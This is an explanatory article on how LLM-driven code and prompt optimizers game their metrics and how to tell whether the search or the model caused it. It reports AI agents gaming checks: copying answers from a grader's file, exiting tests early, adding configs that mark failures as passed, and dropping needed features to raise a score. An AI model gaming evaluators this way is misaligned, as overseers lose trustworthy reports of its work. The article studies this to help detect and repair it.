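# When an LLM-Driven Optimizer Games Its Metric: Telling the Search's Share from the Model's

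## How language-model optimizers work and how their metrics are gamed

An LLM-driven optimizer is a program that improves a piece of text, usually code or a prompt, by asking a large language model (LLM) for new versions and keeping the ones that score well. Engineers have used such optimizers to schedule jobs in data centers and to speed up the training of other models, and mathematicians have used them to look for new constructions. Each version the LLM writes is called a candidate. An evaluator, which may be a short script, a test set or a second model acting as judge, gives each candidate a numerical score. The LLM that writes the candidates is called the inner model. The code around it, which requests candidates, scores them and chooses which to keep and build on, is called the outer search.

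The score is a proxy for some purpose, and a candidate can raise the score without serving that purpose. When the winner of a long run does this, the outer search may have kept a proposal that happened to exploit the evaluator, or the inner model may have identified a weakness in the evaluator and written a candidate to exploit it. The finished program can look much the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes some work.

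### One cycle of the loop

The design of language-model optimizers comes from evolutionary computation, which develops programs through random change and selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such optimizer, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, as a generator that mutates the better programs in a population and a fitness function, typically supplied by the user, that scores programs.

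A cycle begins with an archive of earlier candidates and their scores. The outer search picks a few as parents, favouring high scorers but leaving room for weaker ones, because a search that only ever edits its current best tends to get stuck. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, shows how this works in detail. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put programs with identical scores on every test input into one cluster, then draw cluster $i$ with probability

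$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the cluster's score and $T$ is a temperature. When $T$ is high, all clusters have similar chances. As $T$ falls, the best cluster takes nearly all the draws. Within a cluster, shorter programs have better odds, which would also favour a cheat that saves code by skipping the work.

Next, the search builds a prompt from the parents and whatever else the designer included. The inner model returns a new program or an edit to an old one. The evaluator runs the result and returns a score, and the search either archives the candidate or discards it. This cycle repeats anywhere from a hundred to a million times, and no step checks how a candidate got its score.

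### Four designs, and what the inner model sees

FunSearch gives its inner model very little information. The user writes a function that scores solutions and a skeleton program with one part left open, such as the rule a greedy algorithm uses to choose its next item. The prompt shows two earlier versions of that rule, with the better one second, then an empty third version for the model to fill in. The system strips out the other functions that precede them. The model can therefore infer which of two attempts did better, but it sees no evaluator source and no error messages (the system discards programs that crash or return invalid output). FunSearch compensates by drawing many samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million from a fast, fairly weak model that they had not trained on their problems. They also kept several separate populations, called islands, and every four hours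 replaced the programs in the worse half of the islands with copies of good programs from the better half.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains several past programs, their scores on each metric, the output from running them, and any background the user adds, such as equations, papers or code snippets. The model replies with blocks that each give a passage to replace and its replacement. The scoring function sits in the same file as the editable code, outside the markers that show what may change. In the paper's sample prompt, the model sees programs and scores. Since users can add code, an operator has to read the assembled prompt to know whether it includes the evaluator's source.

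Designers sometimes have good reasons to tell the model about its evaluator. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve rounded every number in a proposed solution to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, so that algorithms that were only approximately correct could not pass. It also prompted the model for solutions close to such numbers.

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) evolves prompts instead of programs. It works on systems that chain several model calls, such as a pipeline that searches for documents, summarizes them and searches again. GEPA splits the training examples into two parts. It runs the current pipeline on a small batch from the first part and records everything the pipeline does. A reflecting model, which is the inner model here, reads the current prompt, that record, the score and written feedback, then rewrites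 the prompt for one step. If the average score on the batch goes up, the new version joins the archive and GEPA scores it on every example in the second part. GEPA picks parents from the candidates that score best on at least one of those examples, and it is more likely to pick candidates that score best on many.

Agrawal and colleagues deliberately give the model the text an evaluator produces while computing a score, including compiler errors and the rubric items an answer failed. A model that reads which rubric items failed learns a good deal about how the evaluator grades, even if it never sees the evaluator's code.

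Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published the simplest of the four designs, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. A coding agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model. It edits one file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and reads one score, validation bits per byte, which measures how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. The agent keeps or discards the change and tries again, about a hundred times a night. The system keeps a single line of accepted edits, with no archive of rival candidates.

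This agent sees more than any of the other inner models. It works inside the project folder, where the evaluation code is in a second file marked "do not modify". Under the instructions in a modified copy of *autoresearch* for Apple computers, the agent must read that file before it begins, log every attempt with its score, and read the error trace when a run crashes. A written rule protects the evaluator there. The same instructions let the agent decide whether to keep or discard each attempt, with numerical thresholds as guidance. The inner model therefore does part of the outer search's job, so dividing the blame between them has to begin with finding out which one made the selection.

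### Lucky samples and missing checks

An exploit is a feature of a candidate that raises its score without serving the purpose behind the score. Suppose an optimization loop evolves a route planner for delivery vans. The evaluator runs each candidate on twenty fixed town maps and scores it by how many kilometres it reports the vans drove, with lower numbers scoring better. A planner that reports the distance in miles has an exploit, because the reported number drops by more than a third while the vans drive just as far.

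Another planner uses a constant, 0.37, to decide when a van turns back. The value happens to suit those twenty towns but has no general merit. This is sample overfitting, where the gain depends on particular test items or random noise and vanishes on fresh ones. A third planner leaves out the farthest addresses, and the evaluator never checks that every parcel arrived. This is a structural flaw, a gap in the evaluator that can be exploited on any test items. Testing on twenty new maps would expose the constant but wouldn't help with the undelivered parcels or the miles.

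Sample overfitting can happen simply because the search picks the candidate with the highest score, which is also the one most likely to have been lucky. If a hundred candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the highest scorer will score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true quality. With seven hundred candidates, it will score about 3.1 above. The search reports that inflated score.

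A small example appeared in autoresearch within days of its release. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement on Karpathy's progress chart was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed sets the random numbers with which training begins, so a gain from changing it is luck. Most of the project's gains were probably more robust. Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) that an agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent.

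Measurements on other loops show how common the problem can be. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took programs that four optimizers had evolved against the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the private tests. Two of the four optimizers had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, an optimizer called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen, so the public score was not a reliable guide even to the direction of the change. The percentages are rough because the sample had only 30 run-problem pairs.

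FunSearch did better on this count. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used one set of generated problems to evolve a rule for packing items into bins, then tested it on standard benchmarks that the search had not used. The rule wasted fewer bins than the usual method on every benchmark, and its lead grew on problems larger than any used to evolve it. This is a held-out evaluation, meaning one that uses data or checks that neither the search nor the model could use.

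*autoresearch at listen*, from the company Listen Labs, describes a metric with a structural flaw. An agent had to improve a classifier, scored on a measure that combines how many of its detections are right with how many true cases it finds. The agent saw that the score would rise by a few points if it removed the part of the program that predicted timestamps. The company needed the timestamps, but the score did not include them, so more test data would not have helped.

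Both sample overfitting and the exploitation of structural flaws can come from either the search or the model. A model that can read the test items can write the answers into a program. The resulting gain vanishes on fresh items, so it counts as sample overfitting, but it comes from the model rather than the search. Random mutation can also exploit a missing check by chance, as many examples from the history of evolutionary computation show.

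### Exploits found without any understanding

For years, researchers in that field traded stories about evolved programs that had succeeded in ways the researchers hadn't expected. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits Joel Lehman and colleagues with collecting the stories in 2020, and presents its own 26 anecdotes from later machine learning as a sequel.

One story in the 2020 collection is about GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by deleting, copying and swapping their existing statements at random. Testers gave it a broken sorting program and checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. GenProg did this without being able to read anything, but a coding model that did the same today would look as if it had read the test and seen the loophole.

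A stranger case comes from the work of Claus Wilke and colleagues, who published a 2001 study of digital organisms under high mutation rates. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated world. They could earn extra processor time, and so copy themselves faster, by carrying out simple computing tasks. Charles Ofria, a member of the group, wanted to study the effects of mutation without this competition to copy faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

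Copying speeds should then have stayed level, and they did for a while before they began to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves. They looked dead in the test but copied faster than ever in the main world, where the inputs varied.

The test removed every mutant that copied itself quickly during testing, while the main world rewarded fast copying. Only a program that behaved differently in the two places could do well under both pressures. Once a chance mutation had made copying depend on the inputs, selection spread it, without any organism knowing it was being tested.

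Ofria first gave the test environment random inputs like those of the main world, so the organisms could no longer recognize the test. Speeds kept rising anyway. The organisms now performed their speed-boosting tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then run fast in the main world. The first trick had depended on particular test inputs, but this one exploited a structural flaw, since a single test will sometimes miss the speedup in an organism that behaves at random. Ofria solved the problem only when he tracked copying speed along whole family lines in the main world and removed any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

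The case shows that an exploit can fit a flaw closely, and even change its behaviour during tests, without any part of the system having understood the flaw. Selection alone produces that kind of fit, given enough variation and time. A close fit in a language-model loop therefore does not by itself show that the model understood the flaw.

### Selection or aim

The case for blaming the outer search starts with the organisms that played dead. Random edits and a filter were enough to produce them, so a stream of competent code from a language model should give the filter much more to work with. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who designed FunSearch, believe its language model makes little use of context about the problem. They treat it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and they found that their results did not depend much on which model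 they used.

Methods that don't understand the task can also match language models at improving a score. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran nine optimizers on the autoresearch task with equal computing budgets. All began at about 0.991 bits per byte, where lower is better. A classical statistical tuner, which adjusts 14 numerical and categorical settings without any information about what they mean, reached 0.9768 on average. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, could rewrite the code freely and reached 0.9770. Models have improved a lot since then, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is stronger now, but it shows that a good score alone is poor evidence that anything in the loop understood the task.

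The case for blaming the inner model rests on what newer designs let it see and how few samples they need. Suppose one blind proposal in ten thousand contains a certain exploit. A million samples, as in FunSearch, would produce it about a hundred times. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples; with five thousand, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is about 39 percent. Over 700 autoresearch experiments, the chance is about 7 percent. This estimate is crude, because selection can assemble an exploit from smaller steps that each raise the score a little, and nobody knows the true rate for a given flaw. Still, when an elaborate exploit appears in the first few dozen proposals, luck is an unlikely explanation.

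Language models have also read a great deal of code, including test suites and the tricks people use to pass them. AlphaEvolve's results improve with a stronger inner model, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from a larger one. A model that can use feedback to find a better algorithm could presumably use the same feedback to find a flaw in the scoring. Dharna and colleagues go further and argue that the abilities of today's large models can "supercharge" the old failures. Listen Labs takes this view of its own agent, which it says knew that the rest of the code needed the timestamps. The company may well be right, but a blind optimizer would also try deleting components early on to see whether the score goes up, so we can't tell from the deletion alone whether the agent's knowledge led to it.

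In many real cases, both the model and the search will contribute to the gaming. The model may use partial information about the scoring to propose an exploit once in fifty tries, and the search then keeps that candidate. Because the exploit scores well, the search puts it in the next prompt as an example of success, and the model copies and refines it. By the end of the run, most candidates in the archive may contain the exploit, so counting them is little help in working out how the first one arose.

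The distinction matters most when repairing the loop. Under blind selection, the risk depends on the number of draws and the quality of the evaluator. Fresh test items in each round, repeated runs with different seeds and a final held-out evaluation will deal with candidates that won by luck. If the evaluator lacks a check, it has to be added. Hiding the evaluator's source does not help, since no proposal depended on it. A different inner model may help if it happens to write fewer candidates whose scores overstate their quality.

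If the model deliberately exploited a gap in the metric, the source code and feedback text it sees are part of the problem. It can also read each new check and work around it, so the engineer has reason to reveal less in the prompt, lock the evaluation files instead of labelling them, or change the model or its instructions. The engineer still needs to add the missing check, but the model may then exploit a different gap.

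Wrong guesses waste a lot of work because evaluators are hard to build even when nothing is gaming them. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the language models, the program database and the prompt builder as parts of the paid service, but not the evaluator, because it depends too heavily on each customer's business. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions. Engineers who must repeat that work after an exploit need to know which part of the loop to change. They can't tell from the winning program alone in the best-known disputed cases, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, and the AI CUDA Engineer, a generator of graphics-chip code.

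## What it means to credit an exploit to the search or to the model

The inner model writes every candidate, including every exploit, and the outer search only selects which candidates to keep. If credit went to whatever wrote the exploit, the model would always get it, and GenProg's random editor would get credit for the sorting program that returned an empty list.

It helps to separate an exploit's origin, the first proposal that contains it, from its spread, its later rise through the archive. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an optimizer, Vesper, in which a second agent reads every candidate that passes evaluation and bars the ones it flags from becoming parents. Such a filter limits an exploit's spread but does nothing about its origin, so the inner model may well write the same exploit again in the next cycle.

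The model also contributes to the spread by copying from the programs in its prompt. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open-weight models on programming problems whose tests could be cheated. The tricks included ending the test run early with a success code and adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. They then gave programs from the cheating models to other models as reference code for different problems. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5 percent of its submissions when given three programs from a model that favoured the configuration-file trick, and in 84.9 percent when given ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 percent.

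### Blind and targeted proposals

To determine the exploit's origin, we need to know whether the proposal was blind or targeted. A proposal is blind if its content does not depend on information about the evaluator's flaw, and targeted if it would have been different had the flaw been different.

A language model can change an algorithm deliberately and still exploit a flaw in the evaluator by accident. *EvoMaestro* (2026) contrasts the random mutations of classical evolutionary algorithms with the edits of a language model, each of which it calls "deliberate and semantically meaningful". That is a fair description of how a model edits code, but a model might delete a slow routine from the van planner because it looks redundant, without having detected that the routine served the farthest addresses or that the evaluator never counts parcels.

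Blind proposals can also cluster around a few forms. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models edit small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, without using a score. In 87 percent of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures. A conventional random mutation operator, starting from the same programs, produced about 143. The results varied a lot by model. In a smaller comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck on a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225. The programs were in a toy language, so the numbers may not carry over to ordinary code. Still, a model that keeps producing the same few structures can also keep producing the same mistake. An exploit that recurs across runs could therefore come from the model's tendency to repeat itself and have nothing to do with the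 evaluator.

### A counterfactual test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to distinguish systems that pursue an outcome from systems that merely produce it. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size blocks a pipe, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, it will start going left.

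The same test works on an inner model. The evaluator for the van planners did not check that every parcel arrived. Suppose an engineer builds a second evaluator that checks the parcels but accepts distances in any unit. The engineer gives the model the same parents and instructions with both evaluators, along with whatever information about each evaluator it would normally receive, and collects a few hundred proposals under each. If the model skips addresses mainly under the first evaluator and reports miles mainly under the second, it is targeting each evaluator's flaw. If both exploits appear equally often under both evaluators, the proposals are blind, even if they look clever.

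The parents have to stay the same because they may already contain an exploit. Otherwise, a model that preserves most of what it receives would seem responsible for an exploit that the search had selected and passed to it.

The other condition, from Kenton and colleagues, is that the system must be able to learn of the change. If FunSearch's model makes the same proposals when the flaw changes, that may only mean that nothing in the prompt revealed the flaw. The same model might behave differently in Karpathy's setup, where it can open the evaluation file. The test's result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and set of permissions, and it can change when those do.

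*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case close to this experiment. An agent running OpenAI's o3 had to find certain trace IDs in a 50-megabyte service log. It listed the task folder, noticed a file that belonged to the grader, and copied the finished answers from it. When Thaman removed access to that file, the same agent searched the log honestly. The setup had no outer search, so selection can't explain the change. But no agent could have copied the answers without access to them. A more informative test would move the answers to a file with a different name and see whether the agent copied them from there.

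The whole loop can pass this test even when the model inside it fails. The model might write both van exploits at the same low rate whatever the evaluator checks. Under the first evaluator, planners that skip addresses score well, and the search fills the archive with them. Under the second, the archive fills with planners that report miles. The loop's output therefore depends on the evaluator's flaw, even though the model's does not. Ofria's digital organisms likewise adapted when he changed their test, though their mutations were as blind as before.

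Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. By their definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone is not. They add that whether something counts as an agent depends on which variables we include in the model of the system. We therefore can't say whether a system aimed at the flaw until we specify what the system includes.

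The boundary can also extend back into the model's training. The cheating models of Hu and colleagues learned to cheat against one particular test framework. In a new loop, one of them could repeat an early exit it learned in training, and the trick could happen to work on the new evaluator. The model would have written the same line under any other evaluator, so the proposal is blind in that loop, even though training had shaped the model to exploit this kind of flaw.

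### How many proposals an exploit needs

Let $p$ be the chance that a single proposal contains the exploit, and suppose the search asks for $N$ independent proposals. The chance that none of them contains it is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1000$, the chance of at least one exploit is 63 percent. With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 10$, it is 89 percent. The first loop draws many proposals from a model that rarely writes the exploit, while the second draws a few from a model that writes it often. Both will probably produce the exploit, so seeing it once is little evidence of which kind of loop we have.

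Measured rates span much of this range. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts and found that they exploited the shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 percent of runs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining but differ in post-training, which for R1-Zero was mostly reinforcement learning. Their rates were 0.6 and 13.9 percent, respectively. At those rates, a search would need 116 independent attempts with V3 to have a better than even chance of finding an exploit, but only five with R1-Zero. The figures are for older models and a few dozen tasks and task chains per model, and each attempt is a whole session with tools rather than a single edit.

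Rates like these don't transfer well from one setup to another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, advises against pooling them. It says a defensible report should state what counts as one attempt, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted once they had closed the loophole. Whether the model could inspect the scoring code is especially relevant here, since the rate may be far higher when it can.

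The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same, and in a real loop every prompt is different. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the more general form

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance for the $i$-th prompt. They were studying rare harmful answers from chatbots, and found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Suppose that in a run of a thousand prompts, ten have a 10 percent chance of producing an exploit and the rest have none. The average is still 0.001, and the chance of at least one exploit is 65 percent, hardly different from before. But an engineer who looked at those ten prompts might find that they all included an error trace from the evaluator. An average rate over the whole run would hide this.

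Feedback can raise $p$ considerably. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 three cheating programs as references, it cheated in 0.8 percent of its first attempts. When they showed it the failure trace from a failed first attempt and let it try again, it cheated at least once in 14.5 percent of cases. Part of the increase must come from the retried problems being harder and the model having more attempts. Even so, a $p$ measured on first attempts would poorly predict how often the model cheats in a loop that returns error messages.

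### What selection can add in one round

There is a limit to how far selection alone can move the output of a model. Suppose the search draws $N$ independent proposals from the same prompt and keeps the best scorer. Some programs are now more likely to come out than they would be from a single draw. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of this shift. For each program that might win, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-$N$ divided by its probability under a single draw, and average these over the winners. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the result is at most

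$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For $N = 10$ the limit is 1.40 nats, and for $N = 1000$ it is 5.91. A hundredfold increase in sampling therefore buys about 4.5 nats.

Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the search draws, it can at most make the better output certain, a shift of 0.69 nats. The expression is close to exact when every individual output is rare, as is usually true of whole programs.

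Their formula for the winner's probability also implies that best-of-$N$ can make any given output at most $N$ times as likely, a cruder limit that is easier to apply. If a model writes an exploit once in a million proposals, picking the best of 1,000 will select it in at most about one round in a thousand. If the exploit wins the first round in most runs, selection alone can't explain it. Either the estimate was wrong, or something in the prompt made the exploit much more likely.

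The bound limits a change in probabilities, so it doesn't measure how bad the winner is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows how to turn it into a limit on the average score by adding an assumption about how widely the model's scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of $D$ nats can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, or about 1.7 standard deviations for ten draws and 3.4 for a thousand. This limit is useful for sample overfitting, where noise is often roughly normal, but of little use for a structural flaw, where one program in a thousand might return a score far higher than a normal distribution would predict.

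The bound also does not apply to a whole run, because the winners of one round go into the prompts for the next and change what the model is likely to write. Over ten successive rounds of best-of-ten, with only a hundred proposals, selection could make a particular chain of ten edits up to $10^{10}$ times more likely, provided the program scores well at every step. A long run can therefore assemble an elaborate exploit without any targeting, and the one-round limit is most informative about exploits that appear whole and early.

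### Splitting the spread into selection and edits

Once an exploit exists, biologists have a tool for describing how it becomes more common. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, divides the change in any trait between two generations into a part due to selection and a part due to biased transmission, meaning systematic differences between parents and their offspring. In the form given by Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, it reads

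$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

For an exploit, $z$ is 1 if a program contains it and 0 if not, so the average $\bar{z}$ is the share of programs that contain it. $w$ is the number of offspring a program leaves, with average $\bar{w}$, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a program's $z$ and the average $z$ of its offspring. The covariance is positive when programs with the exploit leave more offspring on average than programs without it. The last term measures how the edits changed $z$.

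The equation can be applied to things that aren't alive. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) applies it to molecules and lists what it needs: an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member, and a map from descendants to ancestors. An optimizer that logs each candidate's parents already has nearly all of this, but someone still has to go through the programs and mark which contain the exploit.

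In a hypothetical example, an archive holds 100 programs, 2 of which contain an exploit. Those 2 score so well that the search gives them 10 offspring each, while the other 98 get 1 each. The inner model's edits remove the exploit from 10 percent of the offspring that would have inherited it and add it to 5 percent of the rest.

The new generation has 118 programs. Without any edits, 20 of them, or 16.9 percent, would contain the exploit. Selection alone raised the share by 14.9 points. The edits then remove the exploit from 2 of those 20 programs and add it to an average of 4.9 of the other 98. That leaves 22.9 of the 118 with the exploit, or 19.4 percent, so the edits added 2.5 points.

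The split of blame, about 86 percent to the search and 14 percent to the model, depends on how we divide the total, and Frank notes that other ways are possible. For instance, we could calculate the effect of the edits on the original population, before selection has changed the mix. The same numbers then give 12.7 points for selection and 4.7 for edits. Both versions add up to 17.4, and we can't determine from the data which one is right.

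Suppose the search and the model behave the same way in the second generation. The exploit's share rises from 19.4 to about 65 percent, with selection adding 51.3 points and the edits subtracting 5.6. The model still adds the exploit to 5 percent of clean programs and removes it from 10 percent of the others, but there are fewer clean programs left, so its edits lower the share overall. Someone who looked only at the second generation might conclude that the model was countering the exploit.

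The edit term also depends on the search in another way. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out that a parent with few offspring contributes little to it. If the model tends to add the exploit mostly to descendants of programs that the search rarely picks, the term stays small however strong that tendency is. The equation also covers only one step at a time, and *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that averages alone are generally not enough to extend it to later generations. The second step above worked only because the trait was yes or no and all the rates stayed fixed.

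The edit term mixes blind and targeted proposals, which is the biggest gap in separating the model's share from the search's. In the illustration, the model adds the exploit to 5 percent of clean programs. It may make that slip in 5 percent of its edits under any evaluator, it may have seen from an error message that a check was missing, or it may have copied the exploit from another program in the prompt. The population counts would be identical in all three cases. Frank describes the term as covering "everything beyond selection", which is too broad to credit to the model or the search. Finding out what the term contains requires changing the flaw, or the information about it, and seeing whether the 5 percent changes.

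Copying can keep an exploit going without any preference for higher scores among the programs that pass. Hu and colleagues worked out when this happens in a chain of models, each of which sees $k$ passing programs from the one before. While cheating programs are rare, their share grows or shrinks by a factor of about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

per step, where $\theta_1$ is the chance that a model cheats after seeing exactly one cheating reference, and $u_0$ is the chance that it solves the problem when no reference cheats. Take $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$. On problems that the model solves 80 percent of the time, the factor is about 0.6 and the exploit dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out of the references. On problems that it solves 20 percent of the time, the factor is 2.5 and the exploit spreads. The model is equally willing to copy in both cases, and only the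 difficulty of the task has changed.

### Weighing the evidence

Usually nobody can replay a finished run with a different flaw. There is a log, a winning program and perhaps some of the model's reasoning, and we have to judge which explanation they favour. The likelihood ratio is the standard way to do this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the proposal was targeted, divided by the probability of seeing it if the proposal was blind:

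$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{targeted})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{blind})}$$

The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence barely changes the odds, however striking it looks.

Knowing when an exploit first appeared is much stronger evidence of targeting than knowing only that it appeared. Suppose, as before, that a targeting model writes the exploit in 20 percent of proposals and a blind one in 0.1 percent. The probability that the exploit appears within the first ten proposals is then 89 percent for the targeting model and 1 percent for the blind one, a ratio of about 90. Someone who had thought the model 20 times as likely to be blind as targeting would, after seeing the exploit that early, favour targeting by more than 4 to 1. If we know only that the exploit appeared at some point in a thousand proposals, the probabilities are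 nearly 100 percent and 63 percent, a ratio of about 1.6.

How credit is divided between the search and the model depends almost entirely on the blind rate, which people tend to guess. The results of Gurkan and colleagues give reason to expect that this rate is sometimes high. If the model produces the exploit in 10 percent of its edits under any evaluator, a blind model has a 65 percent chance of producing it at least once in ten proposals, and the ratio drops from 90 to about 1.4. Experiments that swap the model or the search while holding the other fixed can help estimate these rates.

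We can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the pieces are independent of one another both among targeted proposals and among blind ones. If a code comment explains the exploit and the model's summary repeats that comment, the two should count as one piece of evidence.

### Why percentage shares fail

It's natural to want a figure at the end of all this, such as 70 percent model and 30 percent search. When an exploit needs both parts, no such figure exists. Consider the chance of getting at least one exploit from a loop with and without targeting, and with one proposal or ten:

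| | 1 proposal | 10 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model ($p = 0.001$) | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Targeting model ($p = 0.2$) | 20% | 89% |

Going from the top left to the bottom right adds about 89 points. If we add the targeting first, it accounts for 20 of those points, or 22 percent, and the extra proposals account for the rest. If we add the extra proposals first, they account for only 1 point, and targeting accounts for 99 percent of the total. Targeting's average share over the two orders is 61 percent, but that number doesn't predict the result of any change an engineer could make to the loop.

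Hu and colleagues found an extreme case of this when training their cheating models. The models first learned facts about the test framework from synthetic documents, then went through reinforcement learning. Models trained in both stages passed the cheating on to others at high rates, but leaving out either stage cut the rate to nearly zero. Each stage was therefore responsible for almost the entire effect, so their shares would add up to about 200 percent.

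A model can also write an exploit on purpose when the search would have found it anyway. Suppose a model that can't see the evaluator's source would write the exploit in 1 percent of its proposals, and the search runs for a thousand proposals. The exploit is then practically certain to appear without any targeting. In the actual run, the model may still have read the evaluator and deliberately written the exploit in its third proposal. Hiding the source would then have delayed the exploit by only about a hundred proposals.

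## Testing the exploit on other evaluators

An engineer who has only the finished program can still learn what kind of flaw an exploit depends on by scoring the program again under other evaluators. If the exploit still raises the score there, it transfers. The test needs no further proposals from the inner model.

Whether a gain transfers to other evaluators does not show whether the model understood the exploit or the search found it blindly. A model can deliberately memorize test items, which produces a gain that does not transfer, and a blind search can stumble on a bias that every available judge has, which produces one that does. People often mistakenly take a failure to transfer as proof of luck, and a successful transfer as proof that the model understood what evaluators reward.

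### Three rescorings, in order

The first rescoring keeps the scoring code but uses new test items from the same source. For the van planners, that means running the same script on twenty new town maps.

The second keeps the fresh items but replaces the code with a version that someone else writes from the same specification without looking at the original. This version might compute the distance from the route itself instead of using the distance the planner reports. If the evaluator is a language model, the equivalent is another model with its own prompt.

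The third uses a judge that gets its evidence in a different way. For example, a driver could follow the routes. If a language model has been grading code by reading it, the engineer could run the code.

The order matters because each step changes one thing. An engineer who went straight to the driver and saw the gain vanish would not know whether the maps, the script or the type of judge was the cause.

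| Cause of the gain | Fresh items, same code | Independent implementation | Different kind of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample overfitting | Vanishes | Stays gone on fresh items | Stays gone on fresh items |
| Flaw in the scoring code | Remains | Vanishes, unless the new code has the same gap | Vanishes, unless the new judge has the same gap |
| Bias shared by many judges | Remains | Remains, often weaker | Vanishes only if the new judge lacks the bias |

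The van planner with the lucky constant fails at the first step, and the one that reports miles fails at the second, once the new script measures the route. For the last row, suppose a language model grades each planner on its written summary of the day's deliveries, and one planner has come to write long, confident summaries. New maps won't expose this planner, and a second language model may well rate its summaries highly too, but the driver would notice the missing parcels.

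At each step, the engineer should also score the program that the search started from, since the new items may be harder for every program. The gain over this starting program should carry over, even if scores fall overall. Even then, a gain can disappear for reasons other than gaming. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports two improvements to graphics-chip programs that disappeared on new settings because the chip was already near its memory limit there, so neither the old program nor the new one could run faster. Noise can also obscure a gain. An accuracy measured on 200 items has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, which is too large to confirm or rule out a gain of 3 points.

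### Rescoring the EvoTrace programs

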